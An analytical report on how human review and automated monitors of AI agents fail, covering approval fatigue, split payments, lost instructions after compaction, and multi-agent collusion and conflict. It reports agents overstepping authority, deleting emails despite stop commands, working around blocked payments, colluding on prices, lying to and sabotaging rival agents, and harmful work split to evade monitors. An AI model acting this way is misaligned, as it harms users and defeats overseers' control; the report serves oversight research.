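A dangerous action can therefore get through because the guard allows it or because a tired reviewer approves it. When the guard escalates more actions, it makes fewer mistakes but the reviewer makes more. Turan ran the model on 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deleting files, and looked for the share of actions to escalate that would let the fewest dangerous ones through.

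| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer does better when the guard escalates fewer actions. 42% of dangerous actions get through when the guard escalates 64% of actions, compared with 57% when it escalates all of them.

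An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, escalating less forces the attacker to send more harmless actions but does not prevent the attack. With a cautious guard that escalates 88% of routine actions, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after only 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalates 26% of them leaves the reviewer fresh enough to catch the attack until the attacker has sent about 100. This reviewer then tires too, and by about 250 harmless actions the attack succeeds as often as it ever does against the cautious guard.

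These percentages are a poor guide to what happens in real companies. Turan alone labelled the 125 actions as safe or dangerous, and deliberately included many that are hard to judge. To see how far reviewers would agree, Turan had AI models play three types of reviewer instead of asking people. The "pragmatic" one labelled 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Someone with a different tolerance for risk could therefore have labelled many actions differently, which would have changed every figure in the table.

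The more basic limitation is that Turan assumed the fatigue instead of measuring it. As Turan acknowledges, the conclusion that escalating everything is worse follows from that assumption. The formula also counts only the number of reviews, so in the model 50 reviews spread over a week tire the reviewer as much as 50 in an hour. The model is useful because it shows that more human review can, in principle, reduce safety. Whether this happens in practice depends on how reliable real reviewers are and how quickly they tire.

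### What users do with permission requests

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* discusses an earlier approval rate of 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 of them. Finding out whether users are reviewing the requests requires checking how they respond to a dangerous one.

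In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid professional testers believed they were taking part in a general coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline fits the idea of approval fatigue, but fatigue was not the main problem. Anthropic's testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands when they had barely started, whereas a fresh reviewer in Turan's model catches everything. Shorter sessions and regular breaks might bring a reviewer back from 5% to 17%, which would still be very poor.

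The experiment probably exaggerates how careless people are in their own work. The testers were using an environment built for the study, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Those who had clicked through 50 requests may have been quicker and less careful from the start. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was explaining why it would stop asking for approval by default. Even so, the experiment is much better evidence than an approval rate. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that companies test their own oversight the same way, by planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

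Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* takes this as a sign that people are good at judging an agent's overall direction. The figure suggests that users read plans, but they may reject one simply because they prefer a different approach. Anthropic did not test whether users notice dangerous plans.

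Many users have largely stopped reviewing individual commands. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, which control the computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Among active users of the command-line version, 5% had a rule allowing every shell command. Another 43% had a rule allowing anything run through a programming language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

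On 14 August, Anthropic began making automatic checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. A classifier now judges each action, and if it keeps blocking Claude Code, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's staff had already switched, and they told the programmer Simon Willison that "almost every single person" at the company used the automatic mode.

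### Whether experienced users supervise less

Anthropic takes the higher rate of interruptions among experienced Claude Code users as a sign that they are still paying attention, even though they approve more actions automatically. But users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32%, users gave missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, they stopped Claude because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, they had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more input however closely users watch.

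A drop in human interventions is just as hard to interpret. Inside Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have become less attentive, or they may have had less to correct.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same change in people who review code written by agents. They studied 11,429 reviews in public software projects over about seven months in 2025, by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten changes proposed by agents. The reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth. The average number of comments they left on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

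Agents may have been writing better code by the end. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, but they did check some other explanations. The proposed changes did not get smaller. Approval rose with a reviewer's experience rather than with the date, whereas it would have risen with the date if the agents had simply improved for everyone. Reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June.

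They conclude that habit is a better explanation than justified trust, mainly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. But people usually comment on problems, so a reviewer who finds fewer problems will approve more and comment less without being any less careful. The median time between a proposal and its review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, which may mean a growing backlog but doesn't show how long anyone spent reading. Even in their latest reviews, these people approved fewer than half of the changes, so they were not simply approving whatever they were given.

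So experienced users examine fewer individual actions, but it is still unknown whether they supervise less well. Anthropic's testers approved one command at a time, and nobody has published a similar experiment with experienced users who let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. That approach is most likely to work for someone running one agent on short tasks. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds in early 2026, so most users could look at what the agent had done before giving it more to do. But the longest turns lasted over 45 minutes, and a person running five agents can watch only one at a time.

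## How acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable result

Even a careful reviewer with plenty of time can miss harm from a combination of actions that are each acceptable. This problem, called action bundling, has two forms, and fixing one can cause the other.

### One approval for many actions, or many approvals and no total

A person can give one approval that covers many actions. An employee who approves an agent's plan to pay the outstanding supplier invoices has authorised every payment that follows, before anyone knows exactly what those payments will be. Standing permissions have the same effect. A Claude Code user who allows the agent to run anything through Python has approved programs that the agent hasn't written yet.

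Such permissions are hard to write well, because the same kind of action can be wanted in one case and unwanted in another. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond those goals. The categories of spending money, sending or publishing information, and deleting things each included actions of both kinds, so a user who gave blanket permission for any of these categories would also have allowed unwanted actions.

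Alternatively, a person can approve every action separately without ever considering the total, as with the thirty small expense claims.

A company that finds a bad payment made under a broad approval might start requiring approval for each payment. Its reviewers would then see every payment but not the total. They would also get many more requests and be more likely to stop reading them.

### Small amounts add up

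A limit on the size of each action caps the total only if the number of actions is also capped. For example, if a company requires a person to approve any transfer of $10,000 or more, an agent can move $108,000 without approval by making twelve transfers of $9,000, because the check compares each transfer with the limit and keeps no record of the others. If the company lowered the limit to $5,000, the agent could still move the same amount in 22 transfers.

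*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) describes an agent that sends $4,800 five times in a row to the same destination. One such transfer is normal, but five suggest structuring, the offence of splitting a payment to stay below a reporting threshold. The paper points out that permission software such as Amazon's, which decides what an agent may do, checks each request without any memory of earlier ones.

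People who structure payments split them into smaller amounts to avoid scrutiny, but an agent could do the same without that aim. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes works around obstacles instead of stopping. If a payment system rejected a transfer of $108,000, an agent with that tendency might try smaller amounts until they went through.

A running total would catch the twelve transfers, but someone has to decide what to add up and over what period. With a daily limit of $20,000, the third transfer in a day would need approval, but the agent could make all twelve without approval by sending two a day for six days. A separate total for each recipient would miss payments spread across twelve accounts. Totals also produce false alarms, since twelve transfers of $9,000 to the same account may be a year's rent. They only work for things measured in the same unit, such as dollars or deleted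 files. Adding up the confidential information an agent has disclosed in twelve emails is much harder, and proposals for cumulative risk scoring try to solve this kind of problem.

### Small chances compound

An agent may also have a small chance of making a serious error at each step. If that chance is 0.5%, each step has a 99.5% chance of going well. The chance that all 200 steps of a task go well is 0.995 to the power of 200, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one serious error is about 63%. For a chance *p* at each of *n* steps, the general formula is:

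*1 − (1 − p)^n*

A reviewer might reasonably accept a 0.5% risk each time an agent asks for approval, but would hardly accept the resulting 63% risk for the whole task. Keeping the whole task's risk to 5% would require a risk of about 0.026%, or one in 3,900, at each step. Because the risk grows with the number of steps, the researcher Takayuki Osogami has proposed limiting how many steps an agent may take in a row.

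The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that an error at one step doesn't make errors at other steps more or less likely. Without that assumption, a 0.5% error rate at each of 200 steps could mean that anywhere from 0.5% to 100% of runs contain an error. The low end occurs if errors always happen together, so that 0.5% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest have no errors. Runs average one error each, so if none has more than one, every run has exactly one and the risk is 100%.

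Real errors probably cluster to some extent, because some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that one task in ten is hard, with a 5% chance of error at each step, and that the agent never makes errors on the rest. The average is still 0.5% per step. Over 200 steps, nearly all the hard tasks go wrong and none of the easy ones do, so the overall risk is about 10% instead of 63%. The hard tasks average ten errors each, which is much worse than the formula suggests. Clustering therefore mainly helps overseers who can tell which tasks are hard.

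*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows when the formula still gives a minimum risk. If every step carries at least a 0.5% risk, however well the run has gone so far, the risk over 200 steps is at least 63%, even if errors aren't independent. The mixture of hard and easy tasks doesn't meet this condition, because after 100 faultless steps the task is almost certainly an easy one and the risk at the next step is close to zero. The total risk of a long run therefore depends heavily on whether the risk per step falls after a series of successful steps.

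The evidence on how the risk of failure builds up over a task is unsettled. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used data on how often agents complete tasks that take people different lengths of time, and suggested that agents have a roughly constant risk of failure throughout a task. With a constant risk, an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. It would complete 80% of tasks that take about 20 minutes.

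Ord changed his mind in 2026 and concluded that the risk of failure probably falls as a task goes on. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates for tasks of different lengths can't show this. If each task has its own constant risk, hard tasks mostly fail even when they are short, while easy ones keep succeeding as they get longer, so the average risk appears to fall. The same curve can appear even if the risk rises within every task.

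In four experiments with two open models, Zhao also doubled the number of steps requested and checked only the steps that the long and short versions shared. Accuracy on those steps fell every time. The largest part of the drop came from the longer lists of material in the prompt. The tasks were artificial, but the result suggests that a company that measures its agent's error rate on short tasks may underestimate the rate on long ones.

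All these data describe failures to complete a task, which is different from causing harm. An agent that gives up has failed without hurting anyone, and one that deletes the wrong files while finishing the job may count as a success.

The formula also has to allow for errors that someone catches in time. If a check catches a share *c* of errors before they do harm, the risk at each step falls from *p* to *p × (1 − c)*. Starting from 0.5% per step, and still assuming independence, the chance of at least one harmful error is:

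| Steps | No errors caught | Half caught | 90% caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 100 | 39% | 22% | 5% |
| 200 | 63% | 39% | 10% |
| 500 | 92% | 71% | 22% |

A good check greatly reduces the risk, but the risk can climb back up if the task is long enough. A reviewer who misses most dangerous commands hardly helps. For example, one who refused 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, would reduce the risk over 200 steps only from 63% to 58%.

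Agents can also correct their own errors, but *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found little sign of this in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The original error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through a run. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only 7. An agent or tool detected some problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, then made the same mistake in a different form.

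Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their figures don't show how often agents correct themselves and succeed. They also had an AI model, Claude, annotate the runs. Still, their findings suggest that the formula can be too optimistic because it treats each error as isolated, when an uncorrected mistake early in a task can make many later steps wrong.

### Steps that are harmful only together

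An agent that handles customer complaints may need to read private records and email people outside the company. Both are normal parts of the job, but if the agent puts information from those records in an email to a supplier, the two steps together leak private data.

A careful check of the email might not catch this, because a list of twenty names looks like any other unless the reviewer knows it came from a file of customers with unpaid medical bills. A running total wouldn't help either, because there is nothing to add up. The agent may also have followed the rules for each step.

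Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that because agents are unpredictable, "seemingly safe individual operations could combine in harmful ways". They don't test this claim, but it is one reason they oppose agents that can write and run their own code beyond preset limits. They prefer systems that leave people some control. Whether that would prevent the problem depends on the kind of control, since someone who approves one step at a time could easily approve every step of a harmful combination.

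Designers can't realistically examine every combination in advance. An agent with 20 tools can use two different tools in 380 sequences and three in 6,840, and whether a sequence is harmful often depends on the data involved. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) concludes from earlier studies of tool-using agents that judging each step in isolation is not enough.

The most direct evidence comes from *SciTrace*, the study of agents for scientific research. In 18 biology tasks and 16 chemistry tasks, a monitor approved every tool call, but another AI model judged the full sequence of the agent's actions to be unsafe. In one of the biology tasks, the monitor approved each of the agent's requests for information, although together they pointed towards dangerous work.

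A checker that considered the whole sequence caught 78.8% of these cases, all of which the monitor had missed. Its rate was lowest, at 64.3%, in information science, where the danger was often that data would leave the system, as with the complaints agent. But in some cases, the harm may not have depended on the combination of steps. If the monitor was too lenient, it may have approved a call that was unsafe by itself, which a stricter monitor could have caught without looking at the sequence.

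### Instructions that get lost in long tasks

People often attach a condition to a broad approval, such as "clean up my inbox, but ask before deleting anything". The condition works only while the agent takes it into account. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). When a long task fills the window, the harness usually replaces the older part of the record with a summary (compaction). The summary may describe the work so far but leave out a condition given at the start.

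Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, believes this happened to her in February 2026. She asked OpenClaw, an agent that can manage email, to suggest what to archive or delete in one of her inboxes. According to Tom's Hardware, she added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. She told it twice to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the Mac mini hosting it to shut it down.

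Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had tested the agent on a small inbox before using it on her real one, which was much larger. By her account, the size of the real inbox triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction. A small test can't reveal a failure that occurs only when the record becomes too long.

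Public information about the case comes from Yue's own account, and some details are uncertain. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails. Compaction may not be the whole explanation. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says she had earlier removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, but might have missed something.

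Experiments show that compaction can cause this kind of failure. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave seven models a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by a long series of harmless tasks and then a request that would break the rule. No model broke the rule while it was visible. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs. Without a rule, they took the same actions in 47% of runs, so compaction removed nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

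Violations depended more on the summary than on the agent that used it. In a smaller comparison, the model GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from summaries by a DeepSeek model. Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company-specific rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms, such as not disclosing personal data, which models often follow without an instruction.

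Chen deliberately made the summaries very short, so the 30% violation rate is probably higher than most users would see. When summaries could run to 300 words, the rate fell to 7%. Copying the rule back into the record after each compaction reduced it to zero in the main experiment, which suggests that this part of the problem is easy to fix.

Agents can also overlook a rule that is still in the record. Shen and colleagues tested this with conversations in which a user set a safety rule, moved on to other things and later returned to the original task. GPT-5.5 completed 1.0% of tasks unsafely after a short conversation and 12.4% after a long one. When the user repeated the rule in the new request, the rate was 1.0% even after a long conversation. *SEQUOR* (2026) found a similar decline in ordinary conversations, where models' accuracy in following a single instruction dropped by more than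 11% over 50 turns. A rule that someone states only once, at the start, is therefore least reliable in long tasks, where people are most likely to depend on it.

### Build-up or one bad action

Agents often overstep with a single action that was wrong from the start. The way to tell this apart from build-up is to ask whether a careful reviewer who knew the user's instructions would object to the action outside its sequence. Nobody would object to one of the $9,000 transfers, but Yue would have objected to the first email OpenClaw deleted. The length of the task probably caused that deletion, and the number of deletions made the damage worse, but a check that compared just one deletion with her instruction could have stopped it. The same is true of the violations that Chen and Shen and colleagues measured.

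Some cases fit this pattern less clearly. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. They attribute the damage to how these steps connected. Asking the wrong person and waiting were each harmless alone, but a reviewer who saw only the renaming would have had good reason to object.

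*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of agents exceeding their authority, also measures single actions. The study, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, uses 286 tasks developed from 44 real cases. Each task has an instruction, criteria for success and a list of one or more actions that the instruction does not authorise. A run counts as exceeding the agent's authority if the agent takes at least one listed action, whether or not further harm follows.

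In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose an error in some code and consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix but exceeds its authority by also posting a reply that contains sensitive code from the user's account. The test environment did not block such actions, but the agent could always complete the task without them. It could also consult a simulated user, who answered questions but did not volunteer the limits on the agent's authority.

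The study covered four models, each with two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations. More reasoning made almost no difference overall. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing and in 21.6% of the rest, although this doesn't prove that consulting the user caused the difference. An AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with 97 of its judgements about authority.

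Zhang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. They built the tasks around pressures to overstep, such as a forbidden shortcut next to a slower permitted route, and 118 of the 286 tasks contained malicious material. Everyday work probably contains fewer such pressures. On the other hand, they didn't count unauthorised actions that weren't on a task's list.

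The 19.2% figure is good evidence that capable agents overstep even in short tasks, but not that acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable result. The researchers limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns, and counted a run if the agent took at least one listed action. An agent that stayed within its authority at every step but still produced a terrible overall result would not be counted.

Reports from outside the laboratory have much the same emphasis. By June 2026, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, kept by the AI evaluation organisation METR, listed 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. METR scores each case for how far the agent overstepped and how much it concealed, but not for whether the harm built up over several steps. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies user-reported failures, 7.5% are actions outside the task's scope and 4.2%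 are consequential actions without permission, and a reviewer could object to most of these individually.

There is therefore much less evidence for build-up in the strict sense, where no single action deserves an objection. The arithmetic of sums and probabilities is certain, but nobody knows how often deployed agents cause harm this way. The best experimental evidence comes from the *SciTrace* tasks. In one real case, the attackers that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 deliberately divided harmful work into harmless-looking tasks. Accidental cases may be rare, or people may not notice them. Yue could see at once that her emails were disappearing, but twelve transfers of $9,000 look like ordinary payments until somebody adds them up.

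## How interacting agents produce outcomes nobody intended

Several agents can each contribute a few steps to a harmful outcome, so that no agent's record contains the whole sequence. The outcome may also depend on how the agents respond to one another, in which case even adding up their separate actions won't explain it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts these failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents have the same goal but their actions don't fit together, as when two oncoming drivers swerve to the same side of the road. In conflict, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for the others. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, which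 usually harms someone else.

Testing agents one at a time can miss all three. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to make way for emergency vehicles by pulling over to the right, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together, the two copies failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while copies without this training failed in 2. Each specialised copy could have passed a separate test of its own country's rule. Similarly, testing an agent alone can miss conflict and price fixing because it has no other agent to fight or collude with.

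Developers rarely test agents together. Anderson writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that the reports developers publish with new models contain almost no such tests. The main exception is Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing vending machine businesses. Testing agents from different companies together is even harder. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) pointed out in a 2025 essay that no framework required or enabled AI companies to do this.

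### When identical agents make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes many of the most detailed experiments. In one, 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment. Each set up a branch, a separate line of work on the same code, and 18 of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents had to create something impressive, and over half built one of two kinds of program. In a fiction workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

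The agents made the same choice because they had the same model and nearly the same information, not because they had agreed on it. A duplicate branch name is only a nuisance, but the same tendency could be dangerous when the choice is risky. Suppose each of 30 agents has a 5% chance of making a bad investment. If their choices are independent, one or two of them will typically make it. If they always choose alike, 95% of the time none of them makes it, and 5% of the time all 30 do. The average loss is the same, but a company that could absorb two bad investments might not survive 30.

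Similar agents are also poor at checking one another. If the errors of *N* agents have an average correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much independent information as this number of separate agents:

*N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)*

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between forecasting agents that used the same model. At that correlation, ten agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten agents got 67.6% of questions right, no better than the 70.2% that one agent got alone. Agreement between such agents is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent triage system in which 57.2% of errors occurred while the agents agreed.

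Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors less than one would expect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate how many flaws the models share, because the study measured each forecast against what happened, and a surprising outcome would make any sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

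Researchers similarly dispute how uniform models' writing is. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, criticise an earlier study for comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, because answers to the same question will naturally look more alike. Some excess similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt made the answers more varied.

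Anthropic doesn't report what 30 human programmers would have called their branches. The programmers might also have favoured a few obvious names, though it is hard to imagine 18 of them choosing the same one. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different information and won't all be Claude.

### Errors that agents pass on as facts

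When one agent's output becomes another's input, the second agent often can't tell which parts are wrong. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. After each rewrite, they tested whether it could still answer ten factual questions about the original. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite.

That means each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining facts. An editor who compared each version only with the one before might accept every rewrite. The model is old, and some of the styles, such as a humorous one, made inaccuracy more likely, so current agents probably lose facts more slowly. But errors can still build up in any chain of agents if nobody checks the results against the original.

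Newer models are better at noticing that a source is unreliable. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent made ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could have caught the lies by comparing the scouts' overlapping reports. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

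Making agents more suspicious would not be enough, because they also need to use information that only another agent has. Anthropic tested this by having groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favored the wrong option, but individual agents also had facts that should have changed the decision. After discussion, groups using Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

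The groups therefore did worse than one well-informed agent, even though they had all the necessary information between them. Ignoring reports that the others didn't confirm would help an agent against the lying scout but hurt it in this test. Structured handoffs, in which agents pass on their evidence with their conclusions, are one way to give the next agent something to check.

### Competition for a shared resource

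Agents can also harm one another by using too much of something they share. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. One such assistant would cause little trouble, but thousands would leave restaurants fully booked but half empty.

Anthropic observed something similar when it asked agents to run jobs on a system with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate wrote background programs that requested a place in the queue 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

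An agent can gain by sending requests more often than the others. Suppose ten agents share a queue that picks requests at random. If nine of them send one request a second and the tenth sends 30, the tenth makes 30 of every 39 requests and gets about 77% of the places. If all ten send 30 a second, each gets 10%, the same share as if they had all sent one, but the system has to handle 30 times as many requests. An overseer who watched only one agent would see it trying hard to finish its job, but not the increase in total load.

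The figures come from a single run, and Anthropic doesn't say how typical it was. Anthropic suggests giving agents a forum where they can agree on rules, but whether this works depends on the model and its instructions. If one organisation controls the queue, limiting each agent's requests would be more dependable than a forum.

Agents sometimes exhaust a resource they share. In GovSim, a set of simulations that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents fished in a shared lake, grazed animals on common land or managed industrial pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models tested kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

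### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Suppose three shops each buy a product for $10, and 90 customers a day buy it from whichever shop is cheapest. If all three charge $16, the customers divide evenly, so each shop sells 30 and makes a profit of $180 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $15 gets all 90 customers and makes $450. Its rivals then have a reason to cut their prices too, which pushes the price down towards $10.

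Now suppose that the day after the first cut, the other shops drop their price to $11, the first shop follows, and the price stays there. Each shop then makes $30 a day. Compared with charging $16, the first shop gained $270 on the first day but loses $150 on every later day. By the end of the third day, it is worse off than if it had never cut its price.

A faster response makes a price cut even less attractive. If the shops are open for ten hours and the rivals respond after one hour, the first shop gains only $27 before the price falls. Shops that expect this have good reason to keep charging $16, even if they have never spoken to one another. Economists call this tacit collusion, as opposed to explicit collusion, where sellers communicate.

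Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents that had the same wholesale cost and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one warned that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round three they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny without communicating directly, by reading a public listings board. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker because fiercely competing sellers would also end up with matching prices, only closer to cost. Anthropic doesn't report how far above cost the prices were.

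Other experiments suggest that language models can collude tacitly, but that this collusion is easy to disrupt. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of agents that valued future profits kept prices above the competitive level. Differences between the agents weakened this effect, although a difference in model size alone did not. Telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, also disrupted it.

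*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found less benefit from variety. Markets with a mix of models were no less collusive overall than markets where every seller used the same model. Only markets where every seller used a different model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. GPT agents, which were the most inclined to raise prices, earned the least in mixed markets, while DeepSeek agents earned the most.

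Training can make collusion more or less likely. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, Claude lied, threatened rivals and formed illegal cartels in Vending-Bench Arena. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8. Training that protects an agent from dishonest rivals can therefore make it compete in ways that are worse for customers.

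### Pricing software in real markets

The evidence from real markets concerns specialised pricing software, not general-purpose agents built on language models. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) examines German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. Stations with nearby competitors increased their margins after adopting it, while those without did not. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

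Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the researchers, summarize the work in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. They report that adopting algorithmic pricing raised margins by about 15% on average, and by almost 40% in small markets where every station adopted it. Hammond and colleagues cite the 28% increase that an earlier version of the study found in markets with two stations.

This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had merely predicted demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. Where all stations adopted the software, they also became more likely to cut their prices immediately after a rival did, as the shops in the example do, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

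However, the researchers had to infer which stations used the software. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of four habits, such as how often it changed its prices, shifted suddenly within four weeks. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies. They also couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same software. This matters because separate programs adapting to one another are a different problem from one program setting prices for several rivals.

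*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) examines the second problem in the Australian electricity market. Large batteries there charge when power is cheap and sell when it is expensive, and software calculates their bids. Two programs, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two thirds of the battery capacity for which the software is known.

Eschenbaum recalculated the market's results as if individual batteries had offered their power at lower prices. During the evening peak, batteries had passed up profitable sales that would have reduced the profits of other batteries using the same software, even batteries owned by competing companies. They bid roughly as if those competitors' profits mattered as much as their owner's. Eschenbaum also put together 500 comparison groups of batteries with different software, and none explained the bids as well.

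The effect appeared only where one program controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity that could influence the price. It cost consumers an estimated $5.5 million a year. A regulator who checked only who owned the batteries would miss it, because on paper the owners are independent competitors. This may not be emergent coordination in the strict sense. Eschenbaum inferred the software's behaviour from its bids, which can't show whether the programs learned to hold back or were designed in a way that had this effect.

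*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found that pricing algorithms may lead to lower prices when they also bid for advertising and customers find it hard to search for alternatives. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about how large a threat self-learning algorithms pose outside the German petrol market.

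Simple programs can also push a price up without benefiting anyone. In a 2011 case that Hammond and colleagues mention, two bots on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for $24 million.

### Conflict between agents with incompatible tasks

Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. At first, none knew the others existed. Each run lasted up to four hours.

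Every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Nobody had told them to fight, and each instruction was ordinary by itself. But the three instructions contradicted one another. A person who read them together would have noticed this at once, while someone who checked them separately would have had no reason to object.

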